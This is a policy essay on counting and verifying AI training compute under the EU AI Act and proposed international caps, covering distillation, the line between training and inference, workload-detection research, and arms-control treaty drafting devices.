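Under the European Union's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the modifier a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

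The European Commission (2025) expected a change of that size to alter a model significantly, and thought the original developer could not reasonably foresee the new risks. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation, so a fixed figure would be stricter on people who modify large models. It cited no measurements to support a third rather than a quarter or a half.

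An earlier draft used a fixed figure of about 3×10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final rule is far more lenient for large models. The table applies the final rule and Scher and colleagues' post-training limit to four cases, assuming an outside company did the extra training.

| Extra training | FLOP | Compared with pre-training | Over one third? | Over 10^23? |
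|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 405B, answer pairs | 5×10^20 | About 0.001% | No | No |
| Llama 3 405B, example answers | 3.5×10^23 | About 1% | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, all post-training | About 8×10^23 | About 25% | No | Yes |
| Composer 1.5, reinforcement learning | Unknown | Over 100% | Yes | Unknown |

DeepSeek-R1's post-training produced one of the best-known jumps in reasoning ability, yet under the Commission's rule an outside company could have done the same work without becoming a provider. The rule compares only the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the original, whereas SALT II's five percent rule for missiles at least compared the finished weapons.

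The rule applies only to developers other than the model's original provider. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how leading developers have shifted from ever-larger pre-training runs to further training of existing models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that under European law, further development by the original provider, however extensive, is part of the model's "lifecycle" and never creates a new model. If SemiAnalysis is right about OpenAI's base model, then o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series could all count as one model in Europe. The Commission expects the original provider to keep a running total of compute throughout the model's life, including after release, which makes this less of a loophole.

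Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over its parameters, so it can be unclear whether the customer or the developer made the change. The Commission would decide this case by case, and suggests looking at who controls the parameters.

A company may also modify a model that another company has already modified. The guidelines compare each change with "the original model" but don't specify which one that is. If each company may compare its work with the model it received, three successive changes that each add 30 percent would more than double the computation (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2) without making anyone a new provider. Moscow benefited from a similar freedom when it chose the old SS-13 as the baseline for the SS-25.

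Modifiers who do not know and cannot estimate how much computation went into the original model must use a substitute cutoff. For the most capable models, this is a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. If the original was trained with 10^27 FLOP, a company that knew this could use a hundred times more computation before becoming a provider than one that did not. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

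The one-third rule is reasonable for its purpose. A new provider has to document only the modification, though it takes on further safety duties if the original was among the most capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the fraction is set high to spare the vast majority of developers from excessive burdens. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act. Enforcement is still new. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

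The one-third fraction would work badly in a compute cap because it would give the largest allowances to people modifying the most powerful models. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a third is 3.3×10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times the total that Scher and colleagues would allow for training any new model.

### A small student with a large teacher

In distillation, the larger model is usually called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The student can learn from text the teacher has written, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Because the student is small, its own training run is small too.

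A small model can gain a lot from a little further training. Erben and colleagues cite results from 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent. Training on model-written text raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent as much computation as its original training. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. Results on a single test overstate what such models can do, since small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason well across many subjects. Erben and colleagues cite later research that puts the threshold for broader reasoning at around 1.6 billion parameters, which is still very small by current standards.

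The compute attributed to a distilled model depends heavily on what a cap counts. In an invented example, a student model with 10 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters. Training the student takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^10 × 2×10^12 = 1.2×10^23 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, but the teacher is larger, so the total is 2 × 2×10^11 × 2×10^12 = 8×10^23 FLOP. Training the teacher had already used 9×10^23 FLOP.

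| What the cap counts | Total FLOP | Verdict under a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.2×10^23 | Legal, at about an eighth of the cap |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 9.2×10^23 | Legal, but only 8% below the cap |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.8×10^24 | Banned |

The total that includes the teacher's output is too close to the cap to be sure which side it falls on. The Commission accepts estimates of training computation that are off by up to 30 percent. Erben and colleagues compared the two standard estimation methods, one based on chips and the other on the model's design, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of either size could put the true total over the cap. The total would also exceed the cap, reaching 1.01×10^24, if the developer discarded a tenth of the teacher's output and generated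 more to replace it.

Existing proposals would treat this student differently. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, generating text doesn't count as training, so only the 1.2×10^23 counts and the run would be legal with approval. But if the student started from an existing open model, the same run would count as post-training and exceed the 10^23 limit.

The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate the teacher model's text, including any text the developer discards, but only if the text is private. They exempt public text because nobody may be able to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore publish the 2 trillion tokens before training on them and cut the total from 9.2×10^23 to 1.2×10^23. Publishing the data would help competitors, which may discourage some companies, but a government trying to stay under a cap might not care.

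Erben and colleagues decide whether to count a teacher model's computation by whether its output is reusable. They would count it when the teacher supplies probabilities during the student's training. Their principles would exclude the generation of ordinary text, because another developer could reuse that text, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data among the things to count. Reusability is a weak reason to exclude text under a cap, since the student learns just as much whether or not anyone else uses it.

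None of the three would count the teacher's own training, and the Commission explicitly exempts it. If it were counted and one teacher trained ten students, the same 9×10^23 FLOP would count ten times, and every student would be illegal even though the teacher was legal. The argument for counting it is that the student's ability ultimately came from that training, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of the ability is due to the computation spent on the teacher. The better rule is to count the student's training and the teacher's generation of text for it, because this covers the computation used to produce that particular student.

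### Proving where a model came from

Any rule that counts more than the latest training run depends on knowing a model's history, which outsiders usually can't check. American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their commercial models without permission. The accuser can see which accounts sent suspicious requests, but not what the accused company did with the answers. The accused company knows what is in its training data and has little reason to show it. It could also attribute any resemblance between the models to training on the public internet, which now contains a great deal of AI-written text.

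Inspecting the data might not reveal distillation, since Erben and colleagues consider it difficult to tell whether a dataset contains model-written text, let alone which model wrote it. They suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers report. That test would flag a secretly distilled student, but also a model whose developer had found a more efficient way to train.

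Records made during training would be better evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check that a developer produced a model as claimed, such as rerunning parts of the training on secure computers. But several of these methods need technology that doesn't exist yet, and the paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. The student in the example falls below that scale, since its training could be finished on sixteen H100s in 88 days. Generating the text with the teacher in that time would take far more chips, but the job could look like ordinary use of a commercial model.

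## Inference or training: one set of chips, two uses

Developers can use the same chips to answer customers' queries, generate training text for a student model, or train a new model. A compute cap that limits training but not inference therefore needs a way to tell the two apart and a rule for jobs that combine them.

### What differs on the chips

The chips produce a token by running their input through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that inference has neither step. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Training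 therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and inference about 2.

Training and inference differ most in the traffic between machines. In a big training run, many copies of the model learn from different data and have to share their proposed changes after each step. Copies that answer users don't need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured this on two machines with two chips each. Traffic between the machines averaged about 1 gigabyte per second in training and 10 kilobytes per second in inference, a ratio of about 100,000 to 1. Their rough calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 gives a similar ratio.

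Training also needs about 6 to 10 times as much fast memory as inference, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for monitoring data centres from the company Lucid Computing. Machines in a training run compute together and then pause to communicate, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no fixed rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which the synchronised peaks of training left about 3 percent of the power supply free for extra machines, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

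An inference service constantly exchanges requests and answers with the outside world, while a training run sends and receives little. But *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the distinctive traffic of training stays on the site's internal network. An inspector therefore needs access to the site to measure it.

### Why the difference is shrinking

Some training methods now need much less traffic between machines. One of them, DiLoCo, lets each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the occasional bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

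More importantly, developers now use inference to improve models. When a model writes synthetic data, the chips do the same work as when it answers a customer. That work becomes part of training only if somebody trains on the text, perhaps months later. A company could also train on answers it had already sold to customers, so that the same computation served both purposes. No measurement of the chips could show in advance whether their output would be used for training.

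Extra computation at run time can also raise a model's ability without changing any parameters. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, as an early sign of this. They warn that methods that use inference much more effectively would endanger the agreement they propose. A model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2×10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning on one hard problem. Five million such attempts would use 10^24 FLOP, as much as the largest training run their draft permits, but none of it would count toward that training limit.

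### Classifying a reinforcement learning job

A reinforcement learning job combines inference and training, because the model first writes attempts at problems and then learns from them. If the developer learns from every token, writing takes 2 of every 8 FLOP, or 25 percent of the total. If the developer uses only a quarter of the tokens, the model writes four for each one it learns from, and writing takes 8 of every 14 FLOP, or about 57 percent. (Some methods also run a reference copy of the model, which this leaves out.)

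The job looks even more like inference when measured in chip time. Chips generating text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Estimates in an AI-generated appendix to Lucid Computing's design imply that these chips perform a little over a quarter as many operations per second as they do in training. The last column of the table rounds this down to a quarter.

| Tokens used for learning | Writing as a share of FLOP | Writing as a share of chip time |
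|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
| One in four | 57% | 84% |
| One in ten | 77% | 93% |

An inspector who checked the chips at random moments would usually find them doing inference. The developer could describe the job as inference with occasional updates, while the inspector could answer that the model was generating text only for use in its own training. As in the Backfire dispute, one side would be arguing from what the equipment does and the other from its purpose.

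Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the whole job is training, but lawyers could dispute whether the compute used to write the text counts toward the total. If a developer spends 9×10^22 FLOP on updates and trains on a quarter of the tokens the model writes, the writing takes another 1.2×10^23 FLOP. The job is under the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP if only the updates count, but more than twice the limit if the writing counts too.

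I think generating text to train a model should count as training, including the discarded attempts, because the developer would not have paid to generate it otherwise. That reasoning is weaker when a model learns from its conversations with paying customers, since the company would have generated that text anyway.

### Methods for telling workloads apart

Companies that rent out chips already record how many each customer uses and for how long, and they often record power use and network traffic. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using these records to classify jobs. They cited a classifier that had distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But they warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial provider would see. They also warned that even a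 5 percent error rate might be too high if providers had to report suspected violations to a regulator.

Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a simpler rule in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. The rule compares a job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as "training", a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all three as "non-training". The customer can also declare that the job is training. A large inference service would easily exceed the thresholds for total computation and speed, so inspectors would often have to examine harmless services. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies can afford to train frontier models. They also discuss how developers could divide jobs to make them harder to classify.

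Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated provider records as usable now and automatic classification as usable where customers cooperate. Ansari added that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised workloads, but several researchers have done so since.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but compared its signal with recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole site's power supply and looked for the regular pulse of training.

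| Study | Tested on | Main result | Training detected under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, 17 AI models | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One chip, one small AI model | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | At least 99.9% |
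| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | At least 87% of runs over a day |

These are good results for ordinary training, and disguising it often slows it considerably, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. But neither they nor Kimpson recorded any reinforcement learning. Their probes might well detect the weight updates in a reinforcement learning job, but this would not show how much of the surrounding inference belonged to the job. A job that only writes synthetic data contains no updates, so Kimpson's monitor would presumably classify it as ordinary service.

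Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs readings that the chips' owner cannot falsify, which would require new security features. Kimpson's monitor depends on honest recordings of the permitted jobs. If the recordings leave one out, the monitor raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But if the owner trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

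A meter on the site's power supply would be easier to install and protect, but it detects a periodic pattern in power use, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. In a reinforcement learning job, long periods of text generation would probably interrupt the pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic about power monitoring, because a steady load of 10 megawatts does not identify a site as an AI data centre. That objection concerns the amount of power, while Kimpson and colleagues rely on the timing of its rises and falls. They have not yet tested their method at a real site.

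Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips that communicate quickly with each other but have only enough outside bandwidth for text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype used a limit of 1 megabyte per second between machines. Their inference jobs stayed below it except when first loading the model, and the limit exposed the DiLoCo run. However, the measurements came from the owner's machines, so the owner could easily have falsified them.

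Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that connection limits may not stop reinforcement learning or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small fraction of the parameters. The limits don't affect training within a single group of chips. At full 16-bit speed, 128 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' post-training limit in about nine days.

Lucid Computing's traffic shaping would make training harder still. Each group of chips would have just enough memory to run a current model, a device would cap the group's outside traffic, and a router would send requests to groups at random, so that one group could not reliably pass work to another. According to an estimate in the design's AI-generated appendix, training a model ten times larger than today's would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. The design gives weaker protection against training smaller models, and when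 the company published it, nobody had built it or tried to defeat it.

Re-running declared work would give inspectors the most information. The owner would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would repeat a sample on computers that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would store a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, which inspectors could later check against the declared work. The gateway is only a schematic design. Baker and colleagues say governments would still have to build the trusted computers, and inspectors would have to allow for chips giving slightly different results when they repeat a job.

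A complete record could show how much of a reinforcement learning job was generating text and how much was updating the model. That would settle the factual dispute, but the parties could still disagree about whether the text generation counted as inference or training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly does not address which workloads an agreement should allow.

### Whether a cap should cover inference

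The main argument for exempting inference is economic. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models while developers stopped training stronger ones. Inspectors would also have less reason to look into what customers were doing.

The exemption assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could cause a catastrophe through use alone, or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that agreements may eventually have to focus on inference or post-training. Amodei's proposed waiting period would control inference in a limited way, by restricting what companies use a new model for. That restriction would be hard to check, because chips running a model that writes code for AI research look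 much like chips running one that writes code for a bank.

Supporters of a broader limit can argue that a cap on training misses the ability a model gains from extra computation at run time. Heim and colleagues note that the amount of inference also indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, which affects how much harm a dangerous model could do. But total computation is a worse guide to danger in inference than in training. A popular service answering simple questions could use far more computation than a laboratory making a few million long attempts at hard problems. A limit on computation per task would track danger better, though negotiators would have to define what counts as a task.

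Governments could instead restrict sites and chips, whatever the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues point out that the number of chips and the hours they run give an upper bound on the size of any job, without anyone having to classify it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether a site's energy use could give a similar bound, since every operation takes energy. These bounds can clear only small sites, because 32 H100s at full 16-bit speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Inspectors could not clear a large commercial service this way, even if it never trained a model.

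Chips that can only do inference would remove some of the uncertainty, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists them among the technologies that need early development. Developers could still use such chips to generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning. Governments could avoid classification entirely only by limiting total computing capacity, which would also restrict the commercial uses that the inference exemption is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues' chip limit does not go that far, so inspectors at monitored sites would still have to determine what the chips were doing.

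## Applying treaty drafting devices to ambiguous workloads

An inspector who knew exactly what every chip was doing would still need the agreement's wording to decide which jobs count toward a cap. Arms control negotiators developed several drafting devices for problems like this. Researchers writing about AI agreements seem to have borrowed arms control's institutions and inspection methods more than its definitions.

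### What AI researchers have taken from arms control

Scher and colleagues give precedents for each article of their draft treaty. They argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language", and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The example is awkward because the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of a "likely" violation of that limit, based on evidence it called ambiguous. A numerical limit can replace a dispute over wording with one over measurement, as the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit did.

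*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five sets of security agreements and concluded that AI institutions would need strong technical staff to keep up with new methods. It points out that New START struggled with hypersonic weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that where formal verification looks intractable, AI governance researchers turn to other parts of the nuclear experience, such as norms, transparency and expert communities.

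Researchers disagree about how useful the most obvious categories, training and inference, would be. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the division of computing power between them among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Baker and colleagues consider that division too coarse for most of the rules they study, because generating synthetic data is inference but may become a growing part of training. Both could be right, since inspectors might be able to measure how many chips are generating text without learning what the text is for.

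### Four jobs and seven clauses

The jobs and clauses below are hypothetical, but the 10^24 FLOP figure comes from Scher and colleagues' draft, and the groups of 128 chips come from an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The assessments of the clauses are inferences from the weapons cases unless attributed to a named source.

Suppose an agreement limits each model to 10^24 FLOP. Its parties want to count everything that developers have spent on producing the model since the agreement began, including text that any model writes for its training. (Governments that regard all text generation as inference would grade the clauses differently.) Inspectors then meet four jobs:

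- **Small fine-tune.** A company adds 10^22 FLOP of training to a model that has already used 9.8×10^23. The total is 9.9×10^23, so the job should pass. The company also answers customers with this model on the same cluster.
- **Distilled student.** A developer trains a small model with 1.2×10^23 FLOP, on text that a large model wrote for it with 1.2×10^24 FLOP on another cluster. The total is 1.32×10^24, so the rule should catch it.
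- **Reinforcement learning run.** A developer improves an old model that took 5×10^24 FLOP to train before the agreement. The model learns from one in ten of the tokens it writes, so the writing takes 10^24 FLOP and the updates 3×10^23. The rule should catch this job too.
- **Inference service.** A company spends 5×10^24 FLOP a month answering users, on chips that trained a model last year. Nobody trains on the answers, so the job should pass.

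Each device gets one sentence. Annex A would name the models that had passed 10^24 FLOP before the agreement.

| Device | Hypothetical clause |
|---|---|
| Named list | No party shall further train any model named in Annex A. |
| Percentage tolerance | All later training of a declared model shall total no more than 5 percent of the computation declared for its original training. |
| Capability definition with an agreed calculation | A model exceeds the limit if its training since this agreement, plus all text generated for that training, comes to more than 10^24 FLOP under the method in Annex B. |
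| Type rule | Once a cluster has trained any model, all its later work with a model shall count as training of that model. |
| Observable difference | Work with a model shall count as inference only on groups of at most 128 chips whose outside connections are too slow for training. |
| Side statement | Each government states that it does not intend to let generated text take any model past the limit. |
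| Temporary protocol | Until the end of 2029, no party shall spend more than 10^23 FLOP generating text to train any one model, and afterwards all such text shall count toward the limit unless the parties agree otherwise. |

The next table tests each clause alone and assumes that inspectors know the facts.

| Device | Small fine-tune (should pass) | Distilled student (should be caught) | Reinforcement learning (should be caught) | Inference service (should pass) |
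|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Passes | Missed | Caught | Passes |
| Percentage tolerance | Passes | Missed | Caught | Passes |
| Agreed calculation | Passes, by 1% | Caught | Caught | Passes |
| Type rule | Wrongly caught | Missed | Caught | Wrongly caught |
| Observable difference | Wrongly caught until refitted | Missed | Caught | Wrongly caught until refitted |
| Side statement | Passes | Promise only | Promise only | Passes |
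| Temporary protocol | Passes | Caught | Caught | Passes |

The student model is the hardest job to cover. Its own training is small, its parameters come from no earlier model, and the large model generated the text elsewhere, so only the two binding clauses that count generated text cover it.

### The calculation carries over, but capability does not

Of the treaty drafting devices, the agreed calculation transfers best to AI workloads. START I's negotiators specified how to calculate a missile's throw-weight, including what to assume about fuel, and a compute agreement could do the same for number formats, discarded text and merged models. This would depend on developers keeping honest records. Outside estimates would not be accurate enough, since the two standard methods of estimating training computation differ by a factor of 1.4 on average and the fine-tune passes by only 1 percent.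 Ansari quotes an admission, from a proposal for accounting standards, that ambiguities in the counting "create loopholes that can undermine regulatory effectiveness".

The capability half of the device does not work for AI workloads. Engineers can calculate from a rocket's design how far it would carry 500 kilograms, whatever its owner plans to do with it. Nobody can predict a model's abilities that way before training it. Applying the missile exporters' phrase "capable of" to the chips instead would bring every AI service into the category, because any chip that can generate text for customers can also generate text to train a student model.

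The draft clause therefore has to refer to purpose, in the words "generated for that training", which is what made the Backfire so hard to classify. The strongest objection is that a developer can choose the purpose afterwards, by selling answers to customers in January and training on them in June. Annex B could reduce the problem by counting any text that somebody trains on, whatever the reason it was generated. Inspectors would then work from the training data, but that data would not include discarded attempts, so they would still need records of the generation.

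### Lists and tolerances need a fixed starting point

A named list works for things that both sides already know. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to scrap by name. A battleship is hard to disguise as a different battleship, but one more step of training changes a model's parameters, and its owner could then claim that it is no longer the model on the list. A clause extending the list to modified versions would rule out that claim, but it would also stop a hospital from making a tiny adjustment to a listed model.

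Scher and colleagues make better use of lists in their draft, where the technical body would keep a whitelist of approved AI techniques and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. SALT II and the INF Treaty banned particular weapons by name, so designers could look for ones the negotiators had not anticipated. Under a whitelist, a new method stays forbidden until officials approve it, though this delays harmless improvements too. A whitelist also doesn't determine how much of an approved technique a developer may use. Even if reinforcement learning were on the list, inspectors would still have to decide whether to count the compute a model uses to generate text during training.

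The percentage tolerance needs a declared baseline, and the student has none. Even where a baseline exists, the allowance grows with it. The updates in the reinforcement learning run equal 6 percent of the old model's training compute, which is just over the tolerance. If the old model had taken 10^25 FLOP to train, the same updates would be 3 percent and would pass. A measurement error of a factor of 1.4 could also turn 6 percent into anything from about 4 to 8.

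SALT II's negotiators chose a five percent tolerance partly because their analysts would have had trouble detecting smaller changes. By that reasoning, a compute tolerance that relied on outside estimates would have to be around 40 percent, which is too loose to be much use. A tolerance is therefore worth having only if the agreement begins with a list of each model's computation and a digital fingerprint of its parameters. That would prevent developers from picking a convenient baseline, as Moscow did with the SS-13.

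### Type rules need a unit that stays put

The strongest objection to carrying over the type rule is that a missile type can stay in service for decades, while a cluster can train a model overnight and serve customers the next morning. This explains the two false positives in the table. Most large clusters will probably train something eventually, and the draft clause would then count every answer they generated from that point on. Counting a harmless AI service could shut it down, whereas counting a harmless silo under SALT II used up one place under a ceiling.

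Sites change more slowly than jobs, so a treaty could classify the site instead of each job. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would register the location, chips and connections of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft would also discourage owners from keeping AI chips alongside other computers, citing START I's ban on basing ICBMs at space-launch sites. Negotiators could go further and separate training sites from inference sites. Any unapproved training at an inference site would then make the whole site count as a training site until inspectors confirmed that it had returned to inference.

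That version of the rule would be much fairer, but companies would dislike it because they save money by moving chips between training and inference as demand changes. It would also miss the student's teacher, which could legally generate its text at an inference site. There is also no natural size at which a group of chips becomes dangerous. Baker and colleagues decline to give an exact threshold because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time.

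### An observable difference needs hardware that cannot do the other job

Scher and colleagues would let their technical body restrict the chips' speed or the connections between them to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into "fixed sets" that are impractical for training. These restrictions come close to SALT II's functionally related observable differences because they would show what a cluster cannot do, rather than just how its owner has labelled it.

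A clause limiting bandwidth between groups of chips would make the reinforcement learning run hard to disguise. After each round of updates, the developer has to send the new parameters to the chips that write the next attempts. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send over a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second. Methods that change only a small fraction of the parameters would need to send far less, so they are the main threat to this clause. The developer could also avoid the limit by keeping the whole job inside one group, but 128 H100s running at full 16-bit speed would need about four months for 1.3×10^24 FLOP, and in practice much longer.

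A tanker without a bomb bay cannot drop bombs, but any hardware that can write an answer for a customer can write the same answer for a student model, because the operation is the same. An observable difference can separate generating text from updating parameters, but an agreement would still need the calculation to decide which text to count.

### Promises and postponement

The side statement is the weakest of the seven devices. The easiest promise to check in Brezhnev's statement on the Backfire bomber was the production rate, so a useful statement on AI would promise something countable, such as the number of chips assigned to writing training text. The Soviet state owned the bomber factory, but private companies own most American AI chips, and a government's statement of intent does not bind them. A law can bind them, and the United States passed one in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons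 Convention to its own companies.

A temporary protocol makes sense if governments agree on the cap but not on whether generated text belongs under it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a similar approach for a whole agreement, which would last for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

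Finke also warns that developers who expect a limit to expire can spend the time preparing, and that the expiry date gives lobbyists a target. SALT II's Protocol left room for such preparation because engineers could go on testing cruise missiles. Under a compute protocol, a developer could stockpile text and train on it the day after the protocol expires. The draft clause would count that text after expiry unless the parties agree otherwise, much as mobile ICBM launchers would have counted once SALT II's Protocol ended.

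However, if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then by the end of 2029 the 10^23 FLOP that the clause allows will be enough for work that would have taken 27 times as much three years earlier. The rules for declared sites may stay useful for longer than this limit. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as dangerous training needs less computation, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, while monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips remain workable.

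### Disputes that outlast the job

A dispute over the SS-25 could last for years and still matter because the missiles were still there, but an AI run could finish before the accused government has to explain it. At the speeds in the earlier example, 5,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues give the government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation.

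The objection is serious but not decisive, because the finished model remains after the job ends. A late ruling could still require the developer to delete it, though somebody might have copied it by then. Classifying a job before it starts is safer, and Scher and colleagues would do this by requiring advance approval. The technical body they propose could also pause a run that looked worrying.

Under START I, the owner's declared throw-weight stood while the commission discussed it. A compute agreement should instead make a disputed job wait during the discussion, even though a government could then raise doubts just to delay a rival. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about stopping work. They would begin with requests for clarification and focused investigations, and keep precautionary shutdowns for extreme cases because of the cost. They also cite a 1985 arms control study that recommended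 a permanent commission of "highly qualified experts".

AI researchers have also copied a weakness of the old commissions. Wasil and colleagues say the START bodies decided everything by consensus, which they warn can produce gridlock. The executive council that Scher and colleagues propose would also need consensus and would begin with only the United States and China, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Wasil and colleagues explain that under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. On a council of two, that would take both votes, so the accused government could not stop an inspection alone.
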